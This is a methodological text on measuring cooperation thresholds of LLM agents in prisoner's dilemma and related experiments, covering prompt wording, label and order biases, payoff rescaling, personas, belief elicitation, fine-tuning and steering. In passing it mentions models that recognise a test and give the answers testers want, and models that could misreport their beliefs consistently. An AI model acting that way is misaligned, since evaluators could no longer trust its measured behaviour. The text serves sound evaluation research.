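Turning reasoning off to save money can change the behavior under study. Kaplan fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. The first model gave the desired answer to self-interest questions 1.2 percentage points less often with reasoning on, a difference too small to detect, and 30.4 points less often with reasoning off. The experimenter should therefore use the reasoning setting the agents will have in practice, and calculate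 the number of calls from a pilot at that setting.

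## Checking whether wording moves the switching point

A measured switching point depends on the prompt as well as the model. Prompts for the same game can list cooperation first or second, label it with different letters, and describe the other player as a rival or a friend. When a model is nearly indifferent between the options, even a slight change in wording can change its choice.

### How a small push becomes a shift

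On a logistic choice curve, the log-odds of cooperating are k(T* − T). Suppose the wording adds a constant push of b, in logit units, toward cooperating. The log-odds become

k(T* − T) + b = k(T* + b/k − T)

The curve keeps its shape, but its switching point moves by b/k.

Suppose agent A favors the letter J by 1.2 logits, and the prompt uses J for cooperating. With k = 4, the shift is 1.2/4 = 0.3, so A switches at 4.2 instead of 3.9. Its curve is then identical to agent B's, assuming B has no letter bias. If J stood for defecting, A would switch at 3.6, and the gap between the agents would appear to be 0.6.

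The bias barely changes A's cooperation rate far from the switching point. The rate rises from 99.6% to 99.9% at T = 2.5 and from 0.03% to 0.1% at T = 5.9. Near the switching point, at T = 4.05, it rises from 35% to 65%. An experimenter who tested the labels only at extreme payoffs would conclude that they have no effect.

The same bias also shifts agents' measured switching points by different amounts. A bias of 1.2 logits shifts the switching point by 0.6 points for an agent with k = 2 and by 0.15 for one with k = 8. Two agents with the same true switching point and the same letter bias could therefore seem to be 0.45 points apart.

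### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number changes the units but not the game. If R, P and S became 30, 10 and 0, agent A should switch at T = 39 and agent B at T = 42. Rescaling is an unusually good test because the experimenter knows in advance that it should have no effect beyond the change of units.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, accepted by *Interface Focus*, applies this test to five commercial models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Two copies of a model played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with the endpoint known in advance. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player to minimize its total penalty. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received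 no penalty and the cooperator received 10.

The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and gave each player a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Ten repetitions of every combination made 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. These were the cooperation rates:

| Factor | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Qwen | Grok |
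|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.7% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 47.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 54.0% | 69.4% | 49.4% | 44.0% |
| 0.25 | 37.1% | 64.4% | 87.2% | 45.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | 42.7% | 59.8% | 80.0% | 43.2% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 57.6% | 77.4% | 41.6% | 80.9% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 63.7% | 71.0% | 42.7% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 41.9% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 43.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 42.2% | 87.7% |
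| 100 | 40.7% | 66.3% | 73.4% | 39.9% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 40.1% | 65.3% | 68.2% | 41.1% | 86.5% |

Every model's rate varied by more than chance would explain. Grok's range was 64 percentage points and Claude's was 8. Claude's result is the closest to chance, because sampling error alone would produce a range of roughly 5 or 6 points with this many games.

GPT and Grok generally cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Averaging the five curves gives a range of only 15 points, compared with 25 for a typical model, because the opposite movements cancel out.

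Most of the change came at factors of 1 or below. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 changed the results for Claude, Gemini and Qwen by about 2 points or less. This fits the similarity experiment by Kundu and colleagues, in which multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference.

**Personas.** The next table shows each model's cooperation rate as a "cooperative" player minus its rate as a "selfish" one, in percentage points. At the two smallest factors, every number in the prompt was 1 or less.

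| Model | Factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Factors 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini but not for Qwen and Grok. The researchers suggest that the story may have confused Qwen and Grok, because a "cooperative" suspect could mean one who helps the interrogator, which in this game means defecting.

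Within each model, the range across the ten factors was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Grok's English range was the largest, at 86 points. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the player to maximize its reward, an error that the researchers kept from the original templates. The differences between languages may therefore come from the instructions rather than the languages themselves.

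These cooperation rates don't prove that any switching point moved, because a change in steepness would also affect them. If an agent responds to absolute differences in points, multiplying every payoff by F makes its log-odds of cooperating Fk(T* − T) + b, with T still in the original units. At T = 5 and b = 0, agent A would cooperate 1.2% of the time when F = 1, 39% when F = 0.1 and 49% when F = 0.01, all with the same switching point.

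A constant bias b moves such an agent's switching point by b/(Fk), so it has a larger effect when the payoffs are small. A bias that shifts the point by 0.3 points at F = 1 shifts it by 3 points at F = 0.1 and by only 0.03 at F = 10.

This can't fully explain the results. A constant push from the persona would act in the same direction at every scale, but Claude's and Gemini's responses reversed. Grok's rate also dropped sharply at 0.5 and 100 and recovered at the next scale factor each time, which a smooth change in steepness is unlikely to produce. The researchers list four possible causes: prompt text that doesn't scale with the payoffs, the way models represent small decimals, differences in training, and a distorted imitation of how people react to stakes. Their design can't tell these causes apart. Sweeping T at several scales would at least show whether the threshold or the steepness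 changes.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used an earlier version of this design, with three factors, two languages and three older models. They call the numbers payoffs, but their labels for the two actions are correct only if the numbers are penalties.

In *Homo-Silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) repeated a human experiment on stake size with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In the original, 162 students cooperated less as the stakes rose from 100 to 400 yen. The researchers gave 400 simulated students per model the same three stakes in different orders. Whatever the stakes, every model cooperated most in the first game and least in the third. If the researchers had used only one order, they could have mistaken this for an effect of stake size. Slightly rewording the instructions also changed GPT-3.5's results considerably,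 but had little effect on the other two models.

### Changing the story

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define a payoff-equivalent framing as a description that keeps the same actions and payoffs, apart from renaming the actions. They reanalyzed an older experiment by Lorè and Heydari that presented the same games either as a business meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. Each model gave 300 answers per game and story. These are the cooperation rates in two of the games, which Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read from published charts:

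| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Stag hunt, business | Stag hunt, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 2 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 56.7% | 100% |

(In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates.)

In a third game, where cooperating was better whatever the other player did, GPT-4 cooperated every time under both stories. The story would have seemed to have no effect on GPT-4 if this had been the only game tested.

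GPT-3.5 changed least in the prisoner's dilemma, but even its 24-point increase corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 logits. For an agent with k = 4, that would move the switching point by 0.4 points of T, more than the gap between A and B. Llama 2's change corresponds to about 5.7 logits, which would move the same agent's switching point by 1.4 points.

These models are now several generations old, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. It's also debatable whether this is a failure of consistency, since an agent that cares more about a friend's payoff than a competitor's has a good reason to act differently even when the payoffs are the same. Experimenters should therefore treat a change in the relationship between the players as a separate condition, not as another paraphrase.

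### Letters and positions

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether models favor particular action labels. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-action games with random payoffs and replied with only a letter. The researchers trained simple linear models, called probes, to estimate the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity. They then calculated which action would earn the most against that strategy.

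In 1,000 games, the model often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled "A", but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was labeled "B". Listing B before A didn't remove the effect, so the bias came from the letter, not its position. Stating the estimated strategy in the prompt reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

The models' estimates of their opponents were much steadier. Reversing the labels, replacing them with Z and Y, or moving information within the prompt left the probes about equally accurate. Retelling the games as a chief executive's financial decisions didn't change the main findings, although the smaller models became worse at inferring the opponent's strategy. Labels can therefore distort a model's final choice even when its estimate of the opponent is stable.

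This matters for the payoff-scaling experiment, where Option A always meant defecting, so a preference for the letter A would have looked like defection. The researchers also recorded a defection if a model failed three times to give a readable answer.

A model can have a letter bias and a position bias at the same time. Suppose agent A favors the letter J by 0.8 logits and the first option by 0.4, with k = 4:

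| Letter for cooperating | Position of cooperating | Push toward cooperating | Measured T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | First | +1.2 | 4.2 |
| J | Second | +0.4 | 4.0 |
| F | First | −0.4 | 3.8 |
| F | Second | −1.2 | 3.6 |

The average is 3.9, the true switching point. If only the position changed and J always meant cooperate, the letter bias would remain and the average would be 4.1. Averaging just the first and last rows would cancel both biases with half as many versions, but wouldn't show how much each bias contributed.

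### Order and paraphrase effects on willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is a switching point measured in money. If a hotel room has a better view, for example, it is the extra price at which a model no longer prefers that room. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated it from 240 choices between two rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They used a temperature of zero, then swapped the two rooms in every question and repeated the experiment. Each cell gives the estimates in Hong Kong dollars before and after the swap:

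| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511, 193 | 116, 365 | 264, 241 |
| Club access | 1,874, 1,529 | 1,349, 1,473 | 849, 725 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325, 517 | 304, 211 | 165, 157 |
| Smartphone | 1,287, 1,259 | 377, 378 | 128, 190 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616, 1,234 | 712, 747 | 439, 403 |

In the original order, Llama seemed to value the harbor view more than four times as highly as GPT-4o did. After the swap, GPT-4o valued it almost twice as highly as Llama did. Some of this reversal may be estimation error, since there were only 240 choices and GPT-4o's first estimate was not significantly different from zero. But an experimenter who used only one order could have ranked either model higher, depending on the order. Other comparisons were the same in both orders. All three models valued club access most, and Llama valued the smartphone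 far more than the others did.

The same data show that a larger bias in logits can be worth less money. Llama favored the first option by about 2 logits and Gemini by 2.4 to 2.9. But Gemini responded to price much more strongly, so its position bias was worth about HK$100 to HK$150, while Llama's was worth roughly HK$660 to HK$960.

Reusens and colleagues also tried three paraphrases, each in both orders. Gemini's estimates changed little, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied most, sometimes becoming negative. Quoting prices in US dollars made little difference, with a few exceptions such as GPT-4o's value for club access. Raising the temperature to 0.7 gave similar estimates.

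The length of a description had a larger effect. Removing the club's list of services roughly halved its value for all three models. Adding a sentence about boats and sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. These edits changed the information as well as the wording, so they don't test paraphrasing alone.

A larger study found that rankings can stay the same even when the estimates change. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, each in two orders, and included a term for position in the fitted statistical model. Kireyev excluded five models that chose the first-listed option 88% to 100% of the time, because their choices gave almost no information about their preferences.

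Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, willingness to pay for one extra review point ranged from $68 to $1,071. Kireyev then retested six models with four new prompts, which used a structured data format, listed price first, added a mild persona, or asked for reasoning before the answer. The rank correlation with the original results was 0.60 for the prompt that asked for reasoning and at least 0.89 for the other three.

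The dollar amounts moved much more. The persona raised Gemma 2 9B's value from $70 to $215, and written reasoning lowered Phi-4 Mini's from $1,020 to $147. The ranking held partly because the models started so far apart, so agents as similar as A and B could easily swap ranks.

Some recent models may hardly react to wording. Of the four that Mikaelson and colleagues tested with price lists, three hardly reacted but the fourth reacted strongly, so an experimenter still has to check.

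### A protocol for comparing two models

The following procedure separates the effects of labels, order, paraphrasing and scale:

1. **Keep the situation fixed.** Every version should describe the same payoffs, number of rounds and relationship between the players.
2. **Write several paraphrases.** Vary the sentences and layout without adding information or emphasis.
3. **Swap labels and order separately.** Each paraphrase then has four versions, as in the example with J and F.
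4. **Add a rescaled control.** Multiply every payoff by 10 in some versions, and divide the resulting switching point by 10.
5. **Give both models the same versions.** Start a new conversation for each call and randomize the order of the calls.
6. **Fit a threshold for each version.** Plot the answers first, and set aside any model that chooses the same letter or position at every payoff.
7. **Average within each paraphrase.** Average the four label-and-order thresholds for each model, then subtract one model's average from the other's.
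8. **Report the gap beside the spread within each model.** Include the result of the rescaled control.

Here are invented results for agents A and B, after averaging over labels and order:

| Paraphrase | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

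The wording moves A's threshold by up to 0.5 points, more than the average gap between the two agents. But it tends to move both thresholds in the same direction, so B has the higher threshold on every paraphrase. The 95% interval for the average gap is 0.18 to 0.42. If the experimenter had tested A only on paraphrase 4 and B only on paraphrase 5, A would have appeared to have the higher threshold.

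The interval reflects variation between paraphrases. It doesn't have to be wider to account for label and order effects, because the design includes every combination, so these effects average out.

With 50 calls near the switching point, each version's threshold has a standard error of about 0.07. Five paraphrases with four versions each would take 1,000 calls per model. At the prices in the earlier cost example, with 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, the whole comparison would cost about $11, not including the rescaled control.

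In the rescaled control, the experimenter should check the threshold and the steepness of the curve separately. If A still switches at 3.9 in the original units but its curve is steeper, rescaling has changed the consistency of its choices but not its preferences. If its threshold moves to 4.3, the choice of units has a larger effect than the difference between the agents. In that case, the experimenter should report each scale separately and give most weight to results for payoffs of the size the agents will face in practice.

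## Deciding what a threshold gap says about disposition

In the invented comparison over five paraphrases, agent B switched at a higher temptation than agent A every time, by 0.3 points on average. The altruism model attributes the gap to disposition, with B weighting the other player's points at 0.4 and A at 0.3. But other differences between two models can produce an equally reliable gap:

| Rival explanation | How it could separate A and B | Check |
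|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | They expect different moves from the other player | Reveal the other player's move, or ask for its probability |
| Misread payoffs | B sometimes swaps the two players' points | Comprehension questions |
| Arithmetic | One makes more mistakes in comparing the options | Put the sums in the prompt |
| Habit of maximizing expected value | A sometimes counts only its own points | Look at very low temptations |
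| Recognition of the game | One recalls the textbook answer | Disguise the game |
| Recognition of a test | One gives the answer it thinks testers want | Put the same choice in a realistic task |

### Misreading, arithmetic and habit

Some of these explanations also change the curve far from the switching point. Suppose A has the same preferences as B, but in 35% of calls it adds up only its own points and defects. Its curve would cross 50% at 3.9 instead of 4.2, but it would also level off at about 65% at low T. At T = 3.1, A would cooperate 64% of the time instead of 96%.

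Suppose instead that B has the same preferences as A, but swaps the two players' points in 35% of calls. In those calls, cooperating looks better whatever the other player does. B's curve would cross 50% at 4.2, but it would never fall below 35%. If neither curve levels off early, the experimenter can reject both explanations in this simple form, but cannot rule out a mistake that becomes more common near T = 4.

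Comprehension questions are more direct. In a separate conversation, the experimenter can ask how many points each player gets if only the agent defects. A wrong answer reveals a comprehension problem, but a right answer is weaker evidence of understanding, because an agent can find a number in a table without using it to choose.

An experimenter can test for arithmetic mistakes by stating in the prompt that defecting gains the agent 1.2 points and costs the other player 3. If the gap disappears, arithmetic mistakes may have caused it. However, the added sentence also draws attention to the other player's loss, which could itself move the switching points.

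### Beliefs about the other player

If the two switching points lie on opposite sides of T = 4, B must have the larger weight in the altruism model, regardless of what either agent believes. But A's average of 3.9 over the five paraphrases has a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 4.2, so its true switching point could be above 4. If B's were too, different beliefs alone could explain the gap. An agent with a weight of 0.367 would switch at 4.1 if it were sure the other player would cooperate, and at 4.4 if it thought cooperation was 45% likely.

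Revealing the other player's move removes this uncertainty, but the switching point may then partly reflect reciprocity. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) gives an example based on an experiment by Shafir and Tversky. A simulated participant's estimated trust was moderate toward a player whose move was unknown, then very low toward one who had competed, then high toward one who had cooperated. In the last case, the participant cited a norm of returning cooperation in its reasoning.

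The experimenter can also ask the agent how likely the other player is to cooperate, preferably in a separate conversation, because the question could change the agent's choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a prompting technique, Social Chain-of-Thought, that is meant to change a model's choice by having it predict its opponent's move first.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests of whether such answers explain a model's decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient, adding the model's diagnosis should not improve a prediction of whether the patient had the condition. The model should also diagnose the condition more often as its stated probability rises.

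All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first test. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. On the second test, nine combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction, six were consistent with a weak shift, and one shifted in the wrong direction.

Passing both tests would not prove that a stated belief is genuine, because a sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs consistently. The first test also requires a known truth, which in a game would be a record of the other players' actual moves.

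### Models that do not act on their beliefs

A model can have an accurate belief and still fail to use it. Sobotka and colleagues used probes to read models' beliefs about their opponents' strategies from the models' internal activity. In about 95% of the repeated games, a model would have earned more by always choosing the best response to the strategy the probes read. For Llama 3.1 70B, doing so would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. The model's actual play covered only 34% of the distance from random to perfect play.

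The models also earned less than they could have if they had acted on their stated beliefs. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent strategy, their choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

These models answered with a single letter, and the problem may be smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

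In a payoff sweep, a weak link between beliefs and actions could flatten the choice curve without moving the switching point. But if a model prefers one letter, the flatter curve would increase how far that preference shifts the switching point. Two models with identical beliefs and preferences could therefore appear to have different dispositions.

Good play doesn't prove an accurate belief either. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) infers a model's beliefs about its opponent from its written reasoning. Against a player who moved at random, the model identified the opponent correctly only 26% of the time but chose the best action 87% of the time, because defecting was the safe choice when it was unsure. The belief mattered more against tit-for-tat. The model cooperated when it identified that opponent correctly, but as mutual defections accumulated,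 it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects.

### Disguised games and reasoning traces

A model that recognizes a prisoner's dilemma may repeat a textbook answer. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, named the actions GREEN and BROWN to make recognition less likely. Even with new labels, a model can still recognize the game from the order of the payoffs. A new story, such as two companies sharing a warehouse, disguises the game more thoroughly, but the story itself can move the switching point. The experimenter should therefore use several disguises and check whether B still switches later than A.

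Reasoning traces can show that a model recognized a game, as when Gemini named Goeree or Holt in its answers to the matching-pennies game. The lack of such a remark proves little, because a model may recognize a game, or suspect a test, without saying so.

Traces may also repeat the prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Another prompt explained that everyone would gain if all the agents lowered their bids, and advised them to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. Agents given this prompt cooperated, and one cited the prompt's "Key Insight" as its reason. That trace shows that the agent followed the advice, but not that the agent would have cooperated without it.

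### Installing a known preference

Researchers can test a measurement method by giving a model a known preference and checking whether the method recovers it. The easiest way is to describe the preference in the prompt. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas with different priorities and estimated their preferences from play in three social dilemmas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average estimated weight on the partner's payoff relative to the persona's own was 0.05 for personas written to give the partner no weight and 0.93 for those written to give the partner all the weight.

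Smaller differences were harder to recover. Personas that gave money a weight of 1/3 or 1/2, relative to equality and the environment, had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. A method that separates a selfish persona from a selfless one may therefore fail to separate weights of 0.3 and 0.4. The model may also have failed to turn the wording into the intended balance.

Fine-tuning gives the experimenter more control. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of risk aversion. For each pair of portfolios, they used the formula from their main experiment to calculate the logit difference that an investor with the target risk aversion, β, would have. Training reduced the squared distance between this target and the model's actual logit difference. They then estimated β from portfolio pairs that the model had not seen in training:

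| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Both estimates differ from their targets by more than three standard errors, so the targets lie outside the 95% intervals, contrary to what the paper states. But these differences are tiny in practice. For the earlier example portfolio, with a 20% standard deviation, they would change the switching return by at most about 0.02 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning changed it from 8.1% to about 5.0% for one target and 6.4% for the other.

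This was a favorable test because the training used the same formula and the same kind of question as the estimator. Fine-tuning also nearly eliminated the model's position bias between identical portfolios, which made its preferences easier to measure. The result shows that the method can recover a preference of the assumed form, but a model's natural preferences may not have that form.

A harder test for A and B would be to train copies of one model on choices about dividing money, so that they have altruism weights of 0.3 and 0.4, and then run the prisoner's dilemma sweep on them. The experimenter should include two copies with equal altruism weights but different beliefs about the other player. If the analysis finds a difference in altruism between those two, it isn't measuring altruism alone.

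A third approach changes the model's internal activity while it runs. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B a series of 3,000 choices between two gambles, each time keeping the gamble it chose and replacing the other. They used the chosen gambles to map its preferences. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted this map from the internal activity the gambles produced, and used its coefficients as a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from that activity.

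Adding the vector made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The vector also changed how the model rated and wrote about 150 everyday risks. A simpler vector, based on words associated with risk and safety, had little effect on the model's choices.

This suggests that choices and judgments about risk share some internal basis. But steering worked best at layer 39 of the network for choices and layer 8 for ratings, so the two may not depend on a single internal setting. The experiment also tested only the direction of the change, not whether a sweep could recover its size.

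### Whether a threshold carries over

Altruism can vary greatly between kinds of task. Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B without personas. In the standard preference tests, all three weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally, which corresponds to a = 1 in the altruism model. In the social dilemmas, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. This change is about ten times the difference between A and B.

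Different beliefs about the partner probably didn't cause the change, because the prompts disclosed the partner's strategy. Poor planning can't fully explain it either, because in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models still earned more for themselves than the tests predicted.

Results carried over better between dilemmas. A model fitted to one dilemma generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the agent acted perfectly on its persona. Models fitted to a game in which players contribute to avoid a shared loss best predicted choices in the others. Even so, the estimated environmental weight for a persona that cared only about the environment was 0.99 in that game but 0.42 in one about managing a shared resource.

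Agentic tasks add more differences, including long histories, tools and partners that adapt. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' internal beliefs became less consistent with the evidence as repeated games went on, and their measure of consistency had fallen below half its initial value by round 10. A switching point from a one-shot game may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will behave at the end of a long negotiation. To test this, the experimenter could have A and B manage a shared computing budget and vary how much each would gain by taking more than its share.

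### Similar groups made of different individuals

A match in group behavior is also weak evidence about individual dispositions. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had nine open-weight models repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people in a network played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. They chose Llama 4 for the detailed comparison because it came closest to the human average. Cooperation fell early and then stabilized, as it had in the human experiment.

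The individuals were much less similar. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals. The Llama agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of only 6.9 points. The agents also responded differently to their neighbors. After an agent cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from the human rate by an average of 39 points across different numbers of cooperating neighbors.

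Replacing 20% of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human data, but the decision rules still differed. Similarly, two models could have the same switching points for different reasons, or form equally cooperative groups despite different switching points.

### A stable trait or a fact about one task

A threshold could reflect a stable trait even if its value changes between tasks, as long as the more generous agent in one task is usually the more generous in others. The persona results support this for large differences, since selfish and selfless personas remained far apart in both the games and the standard tests. The steering experiment is also consistent with it, because one internal change affected several kinds of behavior.

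The opposing view is that a threshold describes a model's response to one task. Yao and colleagues modeled their agents as giving other players' payoffs a weight that changes during the game. When agents can see each other's actions and everyone cooperates, the weight equals the share of rounds remaining. In a ten-round game, it is 0.9 after the first round, 0.5 after the fifth and zero at the end. The weight falls sharply if an opponent stops cooperating, and is close to zero if the agents see only the group's total. The exact formula is tentative because the researchers derived these rules from the agents' reasoning and behavior. Still, no single weight would describe such an agent.

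Hashidate raises a related objection, arguing that players' beliefs about each other's altruism sustain cooperation, rather than altruism itself. On that view, a change of partner could reverse the order of two agents' thresholds even if neither agent's preferences had changed.

The two views make different predictions about new tasks. If A and B were equally likely to be the more generous in each of five independent tasks, B would be more generous in all five only about 3% of the time. The evidence favors a trait for differences as large as those between selfish and selfless personas, but none of these studies establishes one for a difference as small as 0.1.

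### A verdict on A and B

The most direct test changes only the other player's points. Suppose the other player has already cooperated. The agent gets R or T, and S is now just what the other player receives if the agent defects. The altruism model gives

T* = (1 + a)R − aS

Lowering S from 0 to −2 should raise A's switching point from 3.9 to 4.5 and B's from 4.2 to 5.0. Dividing each increase by 2 gives the weights, 0.3 and 0.4. A constant bias toward cooperating doesn't affect these increases, as long as the steepness stays the same. If an agent considers only its own gain, its switching point wouldn't change. To avoid negative numbers, the experimenter can add 2 to every payoff in both versions.

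Detecting that B's increase is 0.2 points larger than A's would take about 200 calls per agent at each value of S, before allowing for variation between prompt versions.

An agent that dislikes being ahead of the other player could produce the same switching points. To separate this motive from altruism, the experimenter can ask how many points the agent would sacrifice so that a player who is already ahead gains 3 more. If A and B are altruists with weights of 0.3 and 0.4, A would sacrifice up to 0.9 points and B up to 1.2, while an agent that only dislikes inequality would sacrifice none.

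| Test | Supports "B gives more weight to others" | Supports only "the models differ on this prompt" |
|---|---|---|
| Other player has already cooperated | B still switches later | The gap disappears |
| S falls from 0 to −2 | B's switching point rises more than A's | Both rise equally, or neither moves |
| T = 3.1 and T = 5.9 | Both agents cooperate nearly always, then almost never | A levels off early, or B never reaches zero |
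| Disguised games | B switches later in each | The order changes |
| Helping a player who is ahead | B gives up more than A | Both give up the same amount |
| Five new tasks | B is more generous in all five | The order varies |

If B passes every test, the experimenter can say that B gives more weight to others than A does, at least across the kinds of task tested. If B passes all but the last two, the experimenter can say only that B is more reluctant than A to exploit a cooperative partner in this game. If the gap persists across the five paraphrases but B fails the other tests, the experimenter can say only that B tolerates more temptation than A in this game, for unknown reasons. If the gap appears under just one wording, the experimenter can say only that the two models differ on that prompt.
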